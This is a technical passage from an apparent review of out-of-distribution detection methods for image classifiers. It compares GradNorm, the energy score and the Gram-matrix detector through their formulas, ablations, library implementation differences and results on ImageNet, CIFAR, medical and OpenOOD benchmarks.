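*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unknown images often have smaller feature norms than known ones, and proposes a detector based on this tendency. It also notes that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can activate a network's filters strongly, so a large norm doesn't guarantee familiar content. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) gives examples of ordinary OOD photographs with larger feature norms than ImageNet images.

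GradNorm uses the L1 norm rather than Euclidean length, which matters for corrupted images. A feature vector with a single activation of 10 has the same Euclidean length as one with a hundred activations of 1, but their L1 norms are 10 and 100. A corruption that weakly activates many channels can therefore raise GradNorm's feature norm far more than it raises the vector's Euclidean length. Pixel noise weakly activates many early ReLU filters, though the effect may not last to the penultimate layer.

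The two factors also affect each other. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that larger feature norms are associated with larger logits and higher class probabilities. Lengthening a feature vector without changing its direction usually makes the classifier more confident, so both factors rise together. The feature vector for the noisy dog in the table must also have changed direction, because its norm nearly doubled while the top probability dropped.

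Losing contrast lowers GradNorm about as much as it lowers the energy score. In the earlier example, halving the contrast halved the logits of 10, 2 and 1. The feature norm also halves, while the output factor falls only from 1.33 to 1.28, so GradNorm drops by 52%.

### The ImageNet results

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from four collections: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-up textures. Classes that overlap ImageNet were removed where necessary. GradNorm's average AUROC was 86.31% and its average FPR95 was 54.70%, compared with 82.74% and 71.03% for the energy score. GradNorm had the higher AUROC on all four collections.

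On a second network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was again about ten points lower than the energy score's, at 41.00% against 51.29%. Its AUROC was less than a point higher, at 88.07% against 87.30%, and the energy score did better on Places. None of these tests used corrupted images. Huang and colleagues aim only to detect inputs for which the classifier should make no prediction, and they describe covariate shift as a case where the classifier should generalise.

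Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show where the ResNet result comes from. The figures are averages over the four collections.

| Version of the score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm: last layer, L1 norm, T = 1 | 86.31% | 54.70% |
| Gradient of the first block only | 76.41% | 73.52% |
| Gradient of the fourth block only | 85.11% | 65.07% |
| Gradient of all weights | 81.14% | 69.35% |
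| Last layer, Euclidean norm | 79.00% | 76.83% |
| Feature norm alone | 74.65% | 71.00% |
| Output factor alone | 81.66% | 73.18% |
| T = 0.0625 | 74.74% | 70.95% |
| T = 2 | 86.13% | 55.19% |
| T = 1,024 | 76.75% | 70.87% |

Adding the gradients of earlier layers made detection worse. Even the first block's gradients were usually larger for ID images, since its AUROC is well above 50% when high values count as ID. This is evidence against applying Lee and AlRegib's prediction to a uniform target, at least on ImageNet, because the early layers are where an unfamiliar image should require new features.

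The output factor has a better AUROC than the feature norm but a slightly worse FPR95. Their product outperforms both, lowering FPR95 by more than 16 points compared with either one, so the two factors must make partly different mistakes on these images.

**Temperature.** At very low T, softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the output factor reaches its ceiling for almost every image and the ranking depends on the feature norm. AUROC is 74.74% at T = 0.0625, close to the 74.65% for the feature norm alone. At high T, the ranking changes because the output factor becomes proportional to the average distance of the logits from their mean, which doesn't level off for confident predictions. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high T to the output factor approaching zero, but shrinking every score in proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. The best setting is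 also less clear than the average suggests, because T = 2 improved AUROC on SUN and Places but lowered it on the other two collections.

The gradient's Euclidean norm also splits into two factors, but both differ from those of the L1 norm. With 1,000 classes, moving from a prediction with all its probability on one class to one spread evenly over ten reduces the Euclidean output factor by more than two thirds, but the L1 output factor by less than 1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works best because higher-order norms give too much weight to the largest entries.

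Using a norm of order 0.8 raised AUROC on Textures from 81.07% to 92.07% but lowered it on iNaturalist from 90.33% to 82.69%. This is likely because, at this order, the output factor increases from 7.4 to 8.4 when a prediction changes from certain to spread over ten classes. A small change in the order of the norm can therefore reverse which predictions are scored as more familiar.

### Two scores called GradNorm

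Lee and AlRegib train their detector on labelled examples of the same kind of unfamiliar image it is tested on. Their published results look far stronger than GradNorm's. They report an AUROC of 99.84% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and at least 99.75% at every severity of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they list. These results show that gradients contain enough information to recognise a known corruption, which is much easier than flagging an unknown one.

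For a closer comparison, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the method on their ImageNet network and trained its detector on random noise instead of the OOD collections. The detector averaged an AUROC of 78.27% and an FPR95 of 70.15%, compared with 86.31% and 54.70% for GradNorm. It had the better AUROC only on Textures, 84.16% against 81.07%. Noise is a poor substitute for photographs of scenes and animals, so the result reflects how the method performs without suitable OOD examples more than how well it can perform.

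The shared vocabulary can cause errors in practice. In the pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm* uses the name GradNorm for a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's method. This version adds up the squared gradient norms, omits the trained detector and treats high values as a sign that an input is *unfamiliar*. According to the documentation, AUROC tends to be about 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex.

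The library's code feeds softmax probabilities into binary cross-entropy with every class marked correct, which reduces the loss to −Σ_c log p_c. The gradient of this loss is C times the gradient in Huang and colleagues' method, where C is the number of classes. So if a user keeps only the last layer's weights, the library's score ranks images in the reverse order of the Euclidean version of Huang and colleagues' score. On their ImageNet benchmark, this reversal would turn an AUROC of 79% into 21%.

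The library offers Huang and colleagues' score separately, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*. Its documentation gives the gradient with respect to the logits as softmax minus 1/C, which matches the derivation above. However, the code again uses binary cross-entropy on softmax probabilities, which, with a target of 1/C, adds a term for one minus each probability. For the last layer's weights in the worked example, this loss gives the clean dog a score of 141.8 and the noisy dog 122.1, so the ranking no longer reverses. Anyone comparing published GradNorm results on corrupted images should check which loss the code computes.

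### Does GradNorm need gradients?

GradNorm is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, so we can't conclude from its success alone that gradients are useful. Igoe and colleagues tested whether other combinations of these quantities would do as well. They first used networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, treating the other two datasets as OOD each time, for a total of six pairs. They then repeated the comparison on Huang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark with the same kind of network.

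| Score | Average AUROC, six small pairs | Average AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output factor alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| MSP | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Energy score | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Feature norm × output factor (GradNorm) | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Feature norm × MSP | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Feature norm × energy score | 89.6% | 87.9% |

Igoe and colleagues found that multiplying the output factor by the feature norm, as GradNorm does, lowered AUROC on five of the six small pairs. With SVHN as ID and MNIST as OOD, it fell from 81.1% to 73.5%. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the feature norm raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. Six pairs from three networks are too few to establish a general ranking, but they show that the feature norm can make detection worse. Lee, Lehman and colleagues measured GradNorm AUROCs of 59% to 70% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the 50%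 expected from guessing.

On ImageNet, by contrast, multiplying by the feature norm improved the output factor, MSP and the energy score, and the product with the energy score beat GradNorm on all four OOD collections. Igoe and colleagues didn't establish why, but one possible reason is that the energy score keeps rising with the top logit, whereas GradNorm's output factor levels off. Replacing the L1 feature norm with one of order 0.3 raised the energy product's average AUROC to 91.7%, but they chose that order using the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

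They also tried a new gradient score, ExGrad, which draws the target label from the classifier's predicted probabilities and averages the resulting gradient norms. It reduces to twice the feature norm times Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c). ExGrad averaged 92.5% on the small pairs, above GradNorm, but only 69.4% on ImageNet. This may be partly because its two factors conflict, since the sum falls as confidence rises while the feature norm tends to be higher for familiar images.

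Reversing the second factor by subtracting it from one should remove that conflict. But multiplying the reversed factor by the feature norm gave an average AUROC of only 74.8% on ImageNet, below the 79.9% of the reversed factor alone, which Igoe and colleagues found puzzling. On each of the four collections, the product's AUROC is within half a point of the AUROC Huang and colleagues measured for the feature norm alone. This suggests that the reversed factor hardly varied between images in that calculation, so multiplying by it barely changed the ranking.

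Igoe and colleagues then tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation. They argued that a network could fit a single image with an artificial target without learning anything about images in general, so their BatchGrad score adds the loss on one training image from each class. If the signal came from a need for new features, gradients from the whole network should detect OOD images better than gradients from the last layer alone. But whole-network gradients had an average AUROC of only 78.7%, against 92.5% for the last layer.

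The whole difference in that average comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the full gradient scored 50.5% and 50.2%, no better than guessing. On the other four pairs the two versions are nearly tied, averaging 92.9% for the full gradient and 92.8% for the last layer. So the experiment gives no sign that deeper gradients help, and its evidence that they hurt comes from one network.

Algebra alone shows that the features and probabilities already determine GradNorm's score, so the gradient adds no information to them. The case against gradients in general is much weaker, because the norm of the last-layer gradient discards which features were active and which classes they supported, and gradients in earlier layers also depend on activations that don't appear in GradNorm's formula. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may contain useful information that existing scores don't exploit.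 Later methods look for it in the gradient's direction, including those in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025).

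## How does the Gram-matrix detector work, and what makes it unstable?

Unlike the energy score and GradNorm, the Gram-matrix detector uses activations from many layers, including the early ones, where a corruption's effect on edges and textures first appears. Its score is a distance from the ranges found in training images. That distance has no upper limit, so a few unusual channels can determine the score.

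### Channel correlations as a description of texture

Sastry and Oore write a layer's output as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. They then compute the Gram matrix:

G = F Fᵀ

The Gram-matrix entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their activations at each position. For example, in a layer with four positions, a fur-like pattern might activate one channel at 2, 2, 0, 0, and brown patches might activate another at 1, 1, 0, 0. The entry for the pair would be 4. If the brown patches were at the other two positions, it would be 0. The diagonal entries, which pair each channel with itself, would be 8 and 2 in both cases.

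These entries are only loosely correlations, because the calculation doesn't subtract each channel's mean or divide by its standard deviation. So an entry also grows when the channels become more active.

Shuffling the positions in the same way for every channel leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the matrix records which patterns occur together and how strongly, but not where. This makes it useful for describing texture. Fur, for example, is recognisable by its mix of local patterns wherever it appears. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) used Gram matrices to give one image the style of another.

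Sastry and Oore compute ten versions of each matrix, for powers p from 1 to 10:

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The detector raises each activation to the power p before computing the Gram matrix, then takes the p-th root of each matrix entry to keep the scale comparable. It uses values of p only up to 10 because higher powers need extra computation to avoid numerical overflow.

Higher powers separate strong peaks from widespread weak activity. Suppose a channel has 1,024 positions. An activation of 0.1 at every position gives a diagonal entry of 10.24 at p = 1, and so does a single activation of 3.2 with zeros elsewhere. At p = 10, the first entry falls to 0.02 and the second stays at 10.24. Sastry and Oore introduced the higher powers after finding that many tiny activations in OOD images could add up to ordinary-looking totals. By this arithmetic, a corruption that adds faint activity everywhere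 should mainly affect the low powers, while one that creates or removes sharp peaks should affect the high powers too.

### From ranges to a single score

For each class, the detector takes all the training images that the network assigns to that class and stores the smallest and largest value of every entry, at every layer and power. It then compares a test image with the ranges for its predicted class. A value inside the range has a deviation of zero. Outside it, the deviation is relative to the nearer bound:

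below the range: (minimum − value) / |minimum|

above the range: (value − maximum) / |maximum|

If the range is 0.01 to 0.5, a value of 0 (0.01 below the minimum) and a value of 1.0 (0.5 above the maximum) both have a deviation of 1.

Now suppose another entry has a maximum of only 0.001, and a corruption raises it to 0.101. Its deviation is 100, as much as a hundred entries at twice their maximum combined. A single nearly inactive channel can therefore dominate the total. Noise could easily cause this if its grain activates a filter that hardly ever responds to clean photographs of dogs.

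In the extreme case, a channel stays at zero for every training image of a class, so its maximum is zero and the formula divides by zero. The official code, Vector Institute's *gram-ood-detection*, adds 0.000001 to each bound before dividing, so a value of 0.1 has a deviation of 100,000. Another library, scio, treats infinite deviations as zero, according to its documentation, so a channel that determines the score in *gram-ood-detection* can have no effect in scio.

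The detector adds up the deviations within each layer, over all entries and powers. It then divides each layer's sum by that layer's average on a set of ID validation images and adds up the results:

total deviation = Σ_layers (layer deviation / average validation deviation of that layer)

This normalisation stops layers with many channels from automatically dominating the score, and it gives more weight to layers where ordinary images rarely leave their ranges. It doesn't solve the silent-channel problem, because it divides every entry in a layer by the same number.

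The average is sensitive to extreme values. If 999 of 1,000 validation images have a deviation of 2 in some layer and one has a deviation of 10,000, the average is about 12 instead of 2, which cuts the layer's weight to a sixth for every future image. Sastry and Oore average their results over ten random sets of validation images. This makes the published figures more reliable, but a deployed detector would normally use only one set.

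The Gram matrix of a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each power. To save time and memory, Sastry and Oore sum each row of the matrix, which leaves one number per channel, and use these row sums for their published results. They report that this changes the results by less than 0.5%.

### Added activation counts for more than lost activation

When activations can't be negative, as after ReLU, Gram-matrix entries can't be negative either. An entry below its training range therefore adds at most 1 to the deviation, while an entry above its range can add any amount. Multiplying the activations by a factor also multiplies each entry by the square of that factor, because entries are built from products of two activations. The table shows the effect on an entry of 2 with a training range of 1 to 4.

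| Change in both channels' activations | New entry | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced to a half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reduced to a tenth | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Doubled | 8 | 1 |
| Multiplied by ten | 200 | 49 |

The formula therefore implies that the detector should respond more strongly to corruptions that increase activations, as pixel noise can in early layers, than to those that reduce them, such as blur or lost contrast. This effect may be weaker in practice for two reasons.

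First, small shortfalls can accumulate across channels. If blur weakens all 512 channels in a layer, it can raise the sum by as much as 512 at each power, while noise might push only a few channels slightly above their ranges.

Second, the paper's code also measures activations before ReLU, where they can be negative. For a ResNet-34, it records 96 maps, of which 51 can contain negative values. Even powers remove the sign, so the limit of 1 still holds, but it can fail at odd powers. For example, with a minimum of 0.01, a value of −1 has a deviation of 101. The limit is therefore unreliable for about a quarter of the combinations of map and power.

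Sastry and Oore's tests on synthetic images are a weak check of the prediction. With 95% of ID images accepted, their CIFAR-10 detectors caught 100% of pure Gaussian noise images and 99.8% of images of smooth blobs with definite edges. Both figures are so close to the maximum that an asymmetry would be hard to detect, and pure noise is very different from a noisy photograph.

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, the conference version of their paper, also looked at the CIFAR-10 images classified as airplanes that had the largest deviations. Those with the largest deviations in the network's early layers sometimes showed a clear shape on a plain background. Their scores could come from shortfalls, because the background has little texture, or from excesses, because the outline is strong. A better test would record shortfalls and excesses separately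 for the same photographs under noise and blur.

### Results on far-OOD and near-OOD images

Sastry and Oore tested the detector on ResNet and DenseNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They compared it with MSP, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN, which adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters the input to separate ID from OOD images. Across 24 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, the Gram detector had the best result in 15, tied for best in 6 and came second in 3. Mahalanobis and ODIN had an advantage because they were tuned on samples from the OOD sets and the Gram detector wasn't. The 2020 version of the paper adds eight combinations and reports that the detector had the best result in 22 of the 32.

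The figures below are percentages of OOD images caught with 95% of ID images accepted. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training set and network | OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | LSUN, resized | 49.8 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN | 50.5 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SVHN | 20.3 | 91.9 | 80.8 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 96.8 | 80.4 |
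| CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 40.3 | 14.5 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |

For cropped LSUN images, which don't carry the traces of resizing, the 99.6% in the first row falls to 89.8%.

The Gram detector is much weaker when the OOD images resemble the training images. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 79.0%, compared with 86.4% for MSP. The 24 combinations don't include these near-OOD pairs, and Sastry and Oore say the method is meant for far-OOD images.

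An obvious explanation is that the detector responds to style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source, so their images have similar textures even though the classes differ. In the 2020 version, Sastry and Oore give three reasons to doubt this:

- Style transfer with Gram matrices works poorly on ResNets and DenseNets, but detection works slightly better on them than on VGG networks, an older design.
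- Images with similar textures have similar first-power matrices in the early layers, but their matrices at higher powers can differ.
- The detector uses every layer, while style transfer uses only selected ones.

None of these is decisive, since a Gram matrix may work poorly for repainting an image but still detect unfamiliar texture well. The results for fully connected networks are stronger evidence. These networks produce lists of activations rather than spatial maps, so their Gram matrices can't describe texture in the usual sense. With three small fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, the detector caught at least 97.5% of Japanese characters and at least 93.5% of clothing images, while MSP caught at most 70.4% and 73.9%, respectively. Checking whether activations stay within their usual ranges can therefore work without describing texture, at least on simple images.

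### Which parts of the method matter?

Sastry and Oore varied three parts of the method. They used the whole matrix, only its diagonal, or only the entries for pairs of different channels. They measured deviations from the training range or from the training average, scaled by the variance. They either normalised the layers or just added them up. The averages below are again percentages of OOD images caught, taken across the 24 combinations.

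| Version | Average | Standard deviation across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix, range, normalised | 95.7 | 5.7 |
| Diagonal only, range, normalised | 95.4 | 6.2 |
| Pairs only, range, normalised | 95.6 | 6.0 |
| Whole matrix, range, not normalised | 90.4 | 13.5 |
| Whole matrix, average and variance, normalised | 89.9 | 14.9 |
| Whole matrix, average and variance, not normalised | 83.3 | 22.0 |

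The correlations between different channels add very little: using only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which describes each channel by itself, lowers performance by 0.3 points on average. The choice of range and normalisation matters far more, affecting both average performance and how much it varies. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with resized LSUN as the OOD data, leaving out the normalisation lowers the share of OOD images detected from 97.0% to 62.4%.

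The best settings for far-OOD images aren't always the best for near-OOD ones. Removing normalisation raises the CIFAR-10 ResNet's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 84.2%. Measuring from the average instead of the range raises the SVHN DenseNet's detection rate against CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 94.2%. Choosing the better setting in advance requires knowing something about the OOD images.

Sastry and Oore compared layers at different depths by building detectors that each used a single block of layers. The early blocks were generally much more informative than the later ones, and the gap was larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. A detector that relies on early layers should be sensitive to blur and noise even when the image's class is still obvious. That sensitivity helps only if the task is to flag corrupted images.

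Sastry and Oore also tested each power separately. Higher powers improved detection in 24 of 28 cases, with little further gain after about the fourth. For both networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, higher powers made detection worse, which they couldn't explain. Even powers usually worked better than odd ones, possibly because positive and negative products cancel at odd powers in the maps recorded before ReLU, so large activations can leave a small total.

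### Ranges that depend on the size of the training set

The smallest and largest values in a sample become more extreme as the sample grows. DEEL's *Gram method*, a notebook for the OODEEL library, points out that more training data therefore makes the detector less sensitive. The ranges can become so wide that most ID images and many OOD images score exactly zero, and the detector can't rank these images against each other.

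If n training images set the range for an entry and a new ID image is drawn from the same distribution, the new image's value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. It therefore falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1). This is about 0.04% for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 0.4% for CIFAR-100, which has 500.

With 512 channels and ten powers, a layer has 5,120 row sums. On average, about 2 of them would fall outside their ranges for a new CIFAR-10 image and about 20 for a new CIFAR-100 image. The row sums are closely correlated, so many images would have none outside and a few would have many. A detector that uses dozens of layers should rarely give a score of exactly zero, but one that uses only two small layers could often give one.

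DEEL replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles. A setting of 0.01 uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training values as the bounds. These bounds become more accurate with more data instead of drifting outwards, and a single strange training image can no longer set one. In DEEL's experiments this improved on the original rule, although the notebook doesn't show the comparison.

The notebook's two examples had very different results. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, with a quantile of 0.01, had an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 4.0%. A small network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested against 5 to 9, with a quantile of 0.2, had an AUROC of 63.7% and an FPR95 of 86.5%. So many scores were still zero that the notebook adds tiny random numbers to break the ties. The digit example also uses the same training images to set the ranges and to represent familiar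 images at test time, which should have made the task easier.

DEEL's printed formula also changes the divisor for an excess from the upper bound to the lower one, possibly by misprint. With a range of 0.01 to 0.5, a value of 1.0 would then have a deviation of 50 instead of 1, greatly increasing the asymmetry between added and lost activation.

### One name, several algorithms

The authors' code divides each deviation by the classifier's softmax confidence, a step that is not in the 2019 paper's formula. A confidence of 0.5, for example, doubles the deviation. The 2020 version describes this step as optional and says it slightly improves detection in some cases. For the SVHN ResNet against CIFAR-10, the code outputs 85.8%, which matches the main published result, while the ablation without this step gives 85.5%.

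*A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) simplifies the method by using only the first power and the outputs of 26 layers. This may suit its data, but it omits the higher powers that most improved Sastry and Oore's results on photographs.

The version in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram* differs much more. By default, its highest power equals the number of layers the user selects, so a detector with four layers uses powers 1 to 4. It groups the training images by their true labels, whereas the original groups them by prediction. The documented formula normalises the layers, but the code omits this step. The code also divides the total by 50, which doesn't affect the ranking.

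The most important difference is that the original stores one range per channel, while the library stores a single minimum and maximum for all channels in a layer. The library then compares this range with the *sum* over all channels of the test image, so almost any image will exceed it.

Suppose a layer has 512 channels, each with a training range of 1 to 4, and a clean photograph has a value of 2 in every channel. Blur then halves all the activations, which lowers each value to 0.5.

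| Image | Deviation, original method | Deviation, pytorch-ood |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | (1,024 − 4) / 4 = 255 |
| Blurred | 512 × 0.5 = 256 | (256 − 4) / 4 = 63 |

The original method gives the blurred image the larger deviation, but the library reverses the order. In this example, the library's version measures total activation, so any corruption that weakens the activations makes an image look more familiar. This follows from the code and invented numbers, not from an experiment, but the reversal could turn a good AUROC into one below 50%.

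The sign of the score can cause a further reversal, because pytorch-ood returns minus the deviation. High values therefore indicate familiar inputs, unlike high values from its GradNorm detector. A comment in the file credits parts of the code to OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Weak Gram results from either library may reflect the ranges, layers and normalisation its code used, so these are worth checking before treating the results as evidence against the published algorithm.

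### Adapted Gram matrices in medical imaging

Medical researchers have tested both the original method and simplified versions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) describes work by Pacheco and colleagues, who used Gram matrices to detect out-of-distribution inputs to a skin-lesion classifier. They found that images from closely related domains were much harder to detect, as with CIFAR.

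Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, use an adapted version of the detector based on Pacheco and colleagues' work. This version takes only the outputs of activation layers, uses only the first power and rescales the entries to between 0 and 1. In their comparison, they also clip every activation above a threshold set separately for each network.

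They compared this version with the original on four networks and six OOD sets, which include ordinary photographs, tissue samples and skin without lesions. With both versions set to accept 95% of ID images, the adapted version caught more OOD images in 20 of the 24 cases, as many in 3 and fewer in 1. With a MobileNet, for example, it caught 98.6% of the skin images that had a box drawn around the lesion, up from 86.9%. AUROC improved less consistently, rising in 16 cases and falling in 6, three of which were on the VGG network.

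So the first power can be enough for skin images, despite its weaker results on CIFAR. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it limits how far an unusually strong activation can push an entry above its range. Huang, Wang and colleagues changed several things at once, so their comparison doesn't show which change helped.

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested the original method on classifiers of skin lesions, lung sounds and movement data from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Some of their test data were for the same medical tasks but came from other devices or settings, which is closer to a corruption benchmark than a test with unrelated images. They used the energy score without fine-tuning. The figures are AUROCs.

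| Classifier | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.9% | 98.7% | 58.3% |
| Skin lesions | Another skin-lesion dataset | 58.2% | 81.1% | 76.2% |
| Lung sounds | Everyday sounds | 99.5% | 99.2% | 56.8% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 86.3% | 83.8% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's | Everyday activities (MHEALTH dataset) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.4% |
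| Parkinson's | Healthy people imitating patients | 99.9% | 100.0% | 95.9% |

The Gram detector beats the energy score in every row, including one where the energy score ranks inputs in the wrong order. It is weaker on the other skin-lesion dataset and the other stethoscope, where it detected only 25.9% and 41.8% of OOD inputs, respectively, while accepting 95% of ID inputs. A medical system would need to detect these inputs, because the skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 74.0% on the other dataset and the lung classifier's fell from 78.5% to 2.1% with the other stethoscope.

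## Why does a score lead one uncorrupted benchmark and fail another?

On OpenOOD v1.5, GradNorm detects far-OOD images slightly better than the energy score does when the classifier is trained on ImageNet, but it does little better than guessing when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10. Neither result involves corrupted images, so a score's performance can vary widely even without corruption.

### Results on four training sets

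Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K), they used one pretrained ResNet-50. The table shows AUROC percentages, with the standard deviation across the three networks where available.

| Training set | OOD group | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
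| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 54.90 ± 0.98 | 58.66 ± 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 57.55 ± 3.22 | 71.73 ± 3.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 70.13 ± 0.47 | 51.66 ± 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 69.14 ± 1.05 | 73.36 ± 1.08 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 72.75 ± 0.48 | 67.67 ± 1.07 |
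| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 84.26 ± 0.87 | 71.19 ± 0.24 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 72.96 | 61.70 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 90.25 | 79.71 |

A newer test closely reproduced the energy results for ImageNet-1K. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) ran their own implementation on the same ResNet-50 and got 75.88% for near-OOD and 88.79% for far-OOD. The far-OOD results for energy and two other methods were about 0.7 points lower than the earlier ones, which Lee and Kang attribute to small differences in the image sets. GradNorm's lead over energy on ImageNet-1K is only 0.78 points and comes from one network, which is not enough to show which score is better.

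CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a cleaner comparison because they use the same architecture, training recipe and four far-OOD sets (MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365). Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowered energy's far-OOD AUROC by 11.4 points and raised GradNorm's by 11.6. Since the far-OOD images were the same, the change must come from the in-distribution images and what the network learned from them.

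GradNorm's poor result on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the feature norm. GradNorm multiplies this norm by an output factor that ranks images much as MSP does. MSP reaches 90.73% on the far-OOD sets, so GradNorm would fall to 57.55% only if many OOD images had larger feature norms than the CIFAR-10 photographs. This fits Igoe and colleagues' finding that the feature norm usually hurt detection on small images but helped on ImageNet. Measuring the norms on the OpenOOD networks would show whether this explanation is right.

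In the two CIFAR benchmarks, "near" and "far" describe the content of the images and don't always predict how hard they are to detect. On CIFAR-100, energy does slightly worse on far-OOD than on near-OOD. On Lee and Kang's own CIFAR-100 ResNet-18s, energy's AUROC was 81.28% for Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set of small photographs, but 78.56% for MNIST's handwritten digits and 77.57% for Places365, which are both far-OOD.

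The training seed can also change the result. The three CIFAR-10 networks have almost the same accuracy, 95.06% with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, but the Gram detector's near-OOD AUROC has a standard deviation of 4.83 points, ten times that of energy. Three networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the seed could easily account for a difference of a few points between two Gram results on CIFAR-10.

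The training recipe can matter far more. Lee and Kang tested two ready-made ImageNet ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. Energy's AUROC, averaged over five OOD sets, was 83.62% on one and 52.52% on the other.

### Two collections of scenes, two opposite results

GradNorm's original CIFAR results differ greatly from those in OpenOOD. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18, and reported an average AUROC of 93.12% on CIFAR-10, slightly above energy's 92.59%. On CIFAR-100, performance with a single network depended heavily on the OOD set.

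| OOD set | Energy FPR95 | GradNorm FPR95 | Energy AUROC | GradNorm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 21.90% | 1.12% | 95.90% | 99.69% |
| Textures | 88.81% | 57.75% | 66.74% | 81.83% |
| SVHN | 89.03% | 76.77% | 76.42% | 79.35% |
| Places365 | 82.55% | 88.74% | 72.98% | 65.99% |
| Average | 70.57% | 56.10% | 78.01% | 81.72% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images, GradNorm wrongly accepts about 1.1% of LSUN images but almost 90% of Places365 images. Both datasets consist of scenes, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference.

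A more likely explanation is how the images were prepared. The LSUN images are random 32-by-32-pixel crops of larger photographs, so one might show only a piece of wall or sky. CIFAR images show whole objects at that size. If the Places365 photographs were shrunk to fit instead of cropped, they would look more like CIFAR images in this respect. Energy has the same large gap between the two sets, so the gap isn't specific to GradNorm.

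The choice of OOD sets could also explain part, but not all, of the gap between GradNorm's CIFAR-10 averages of 93.12% in Huang and colleagues' tests and 57.55% in OpenOOD. Three of OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets also appear in Huang and colleagues' tests (SVHN, 96.66%; Textures, 90.76%; Places365, 85.20%). If GradNorm had scored the same on these in OpenOOD, its average over all four would have been at least 68.2%, even with an AUROC of zero on MNIST. The rest of the gap must come from something else, most likely the network and its training. Energy's average differed much less, at 90.4% on those three sets in Huang and colleagues' tests and 91.2% on OpenOOD's four.

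### How much did resizing help the Gram detector?

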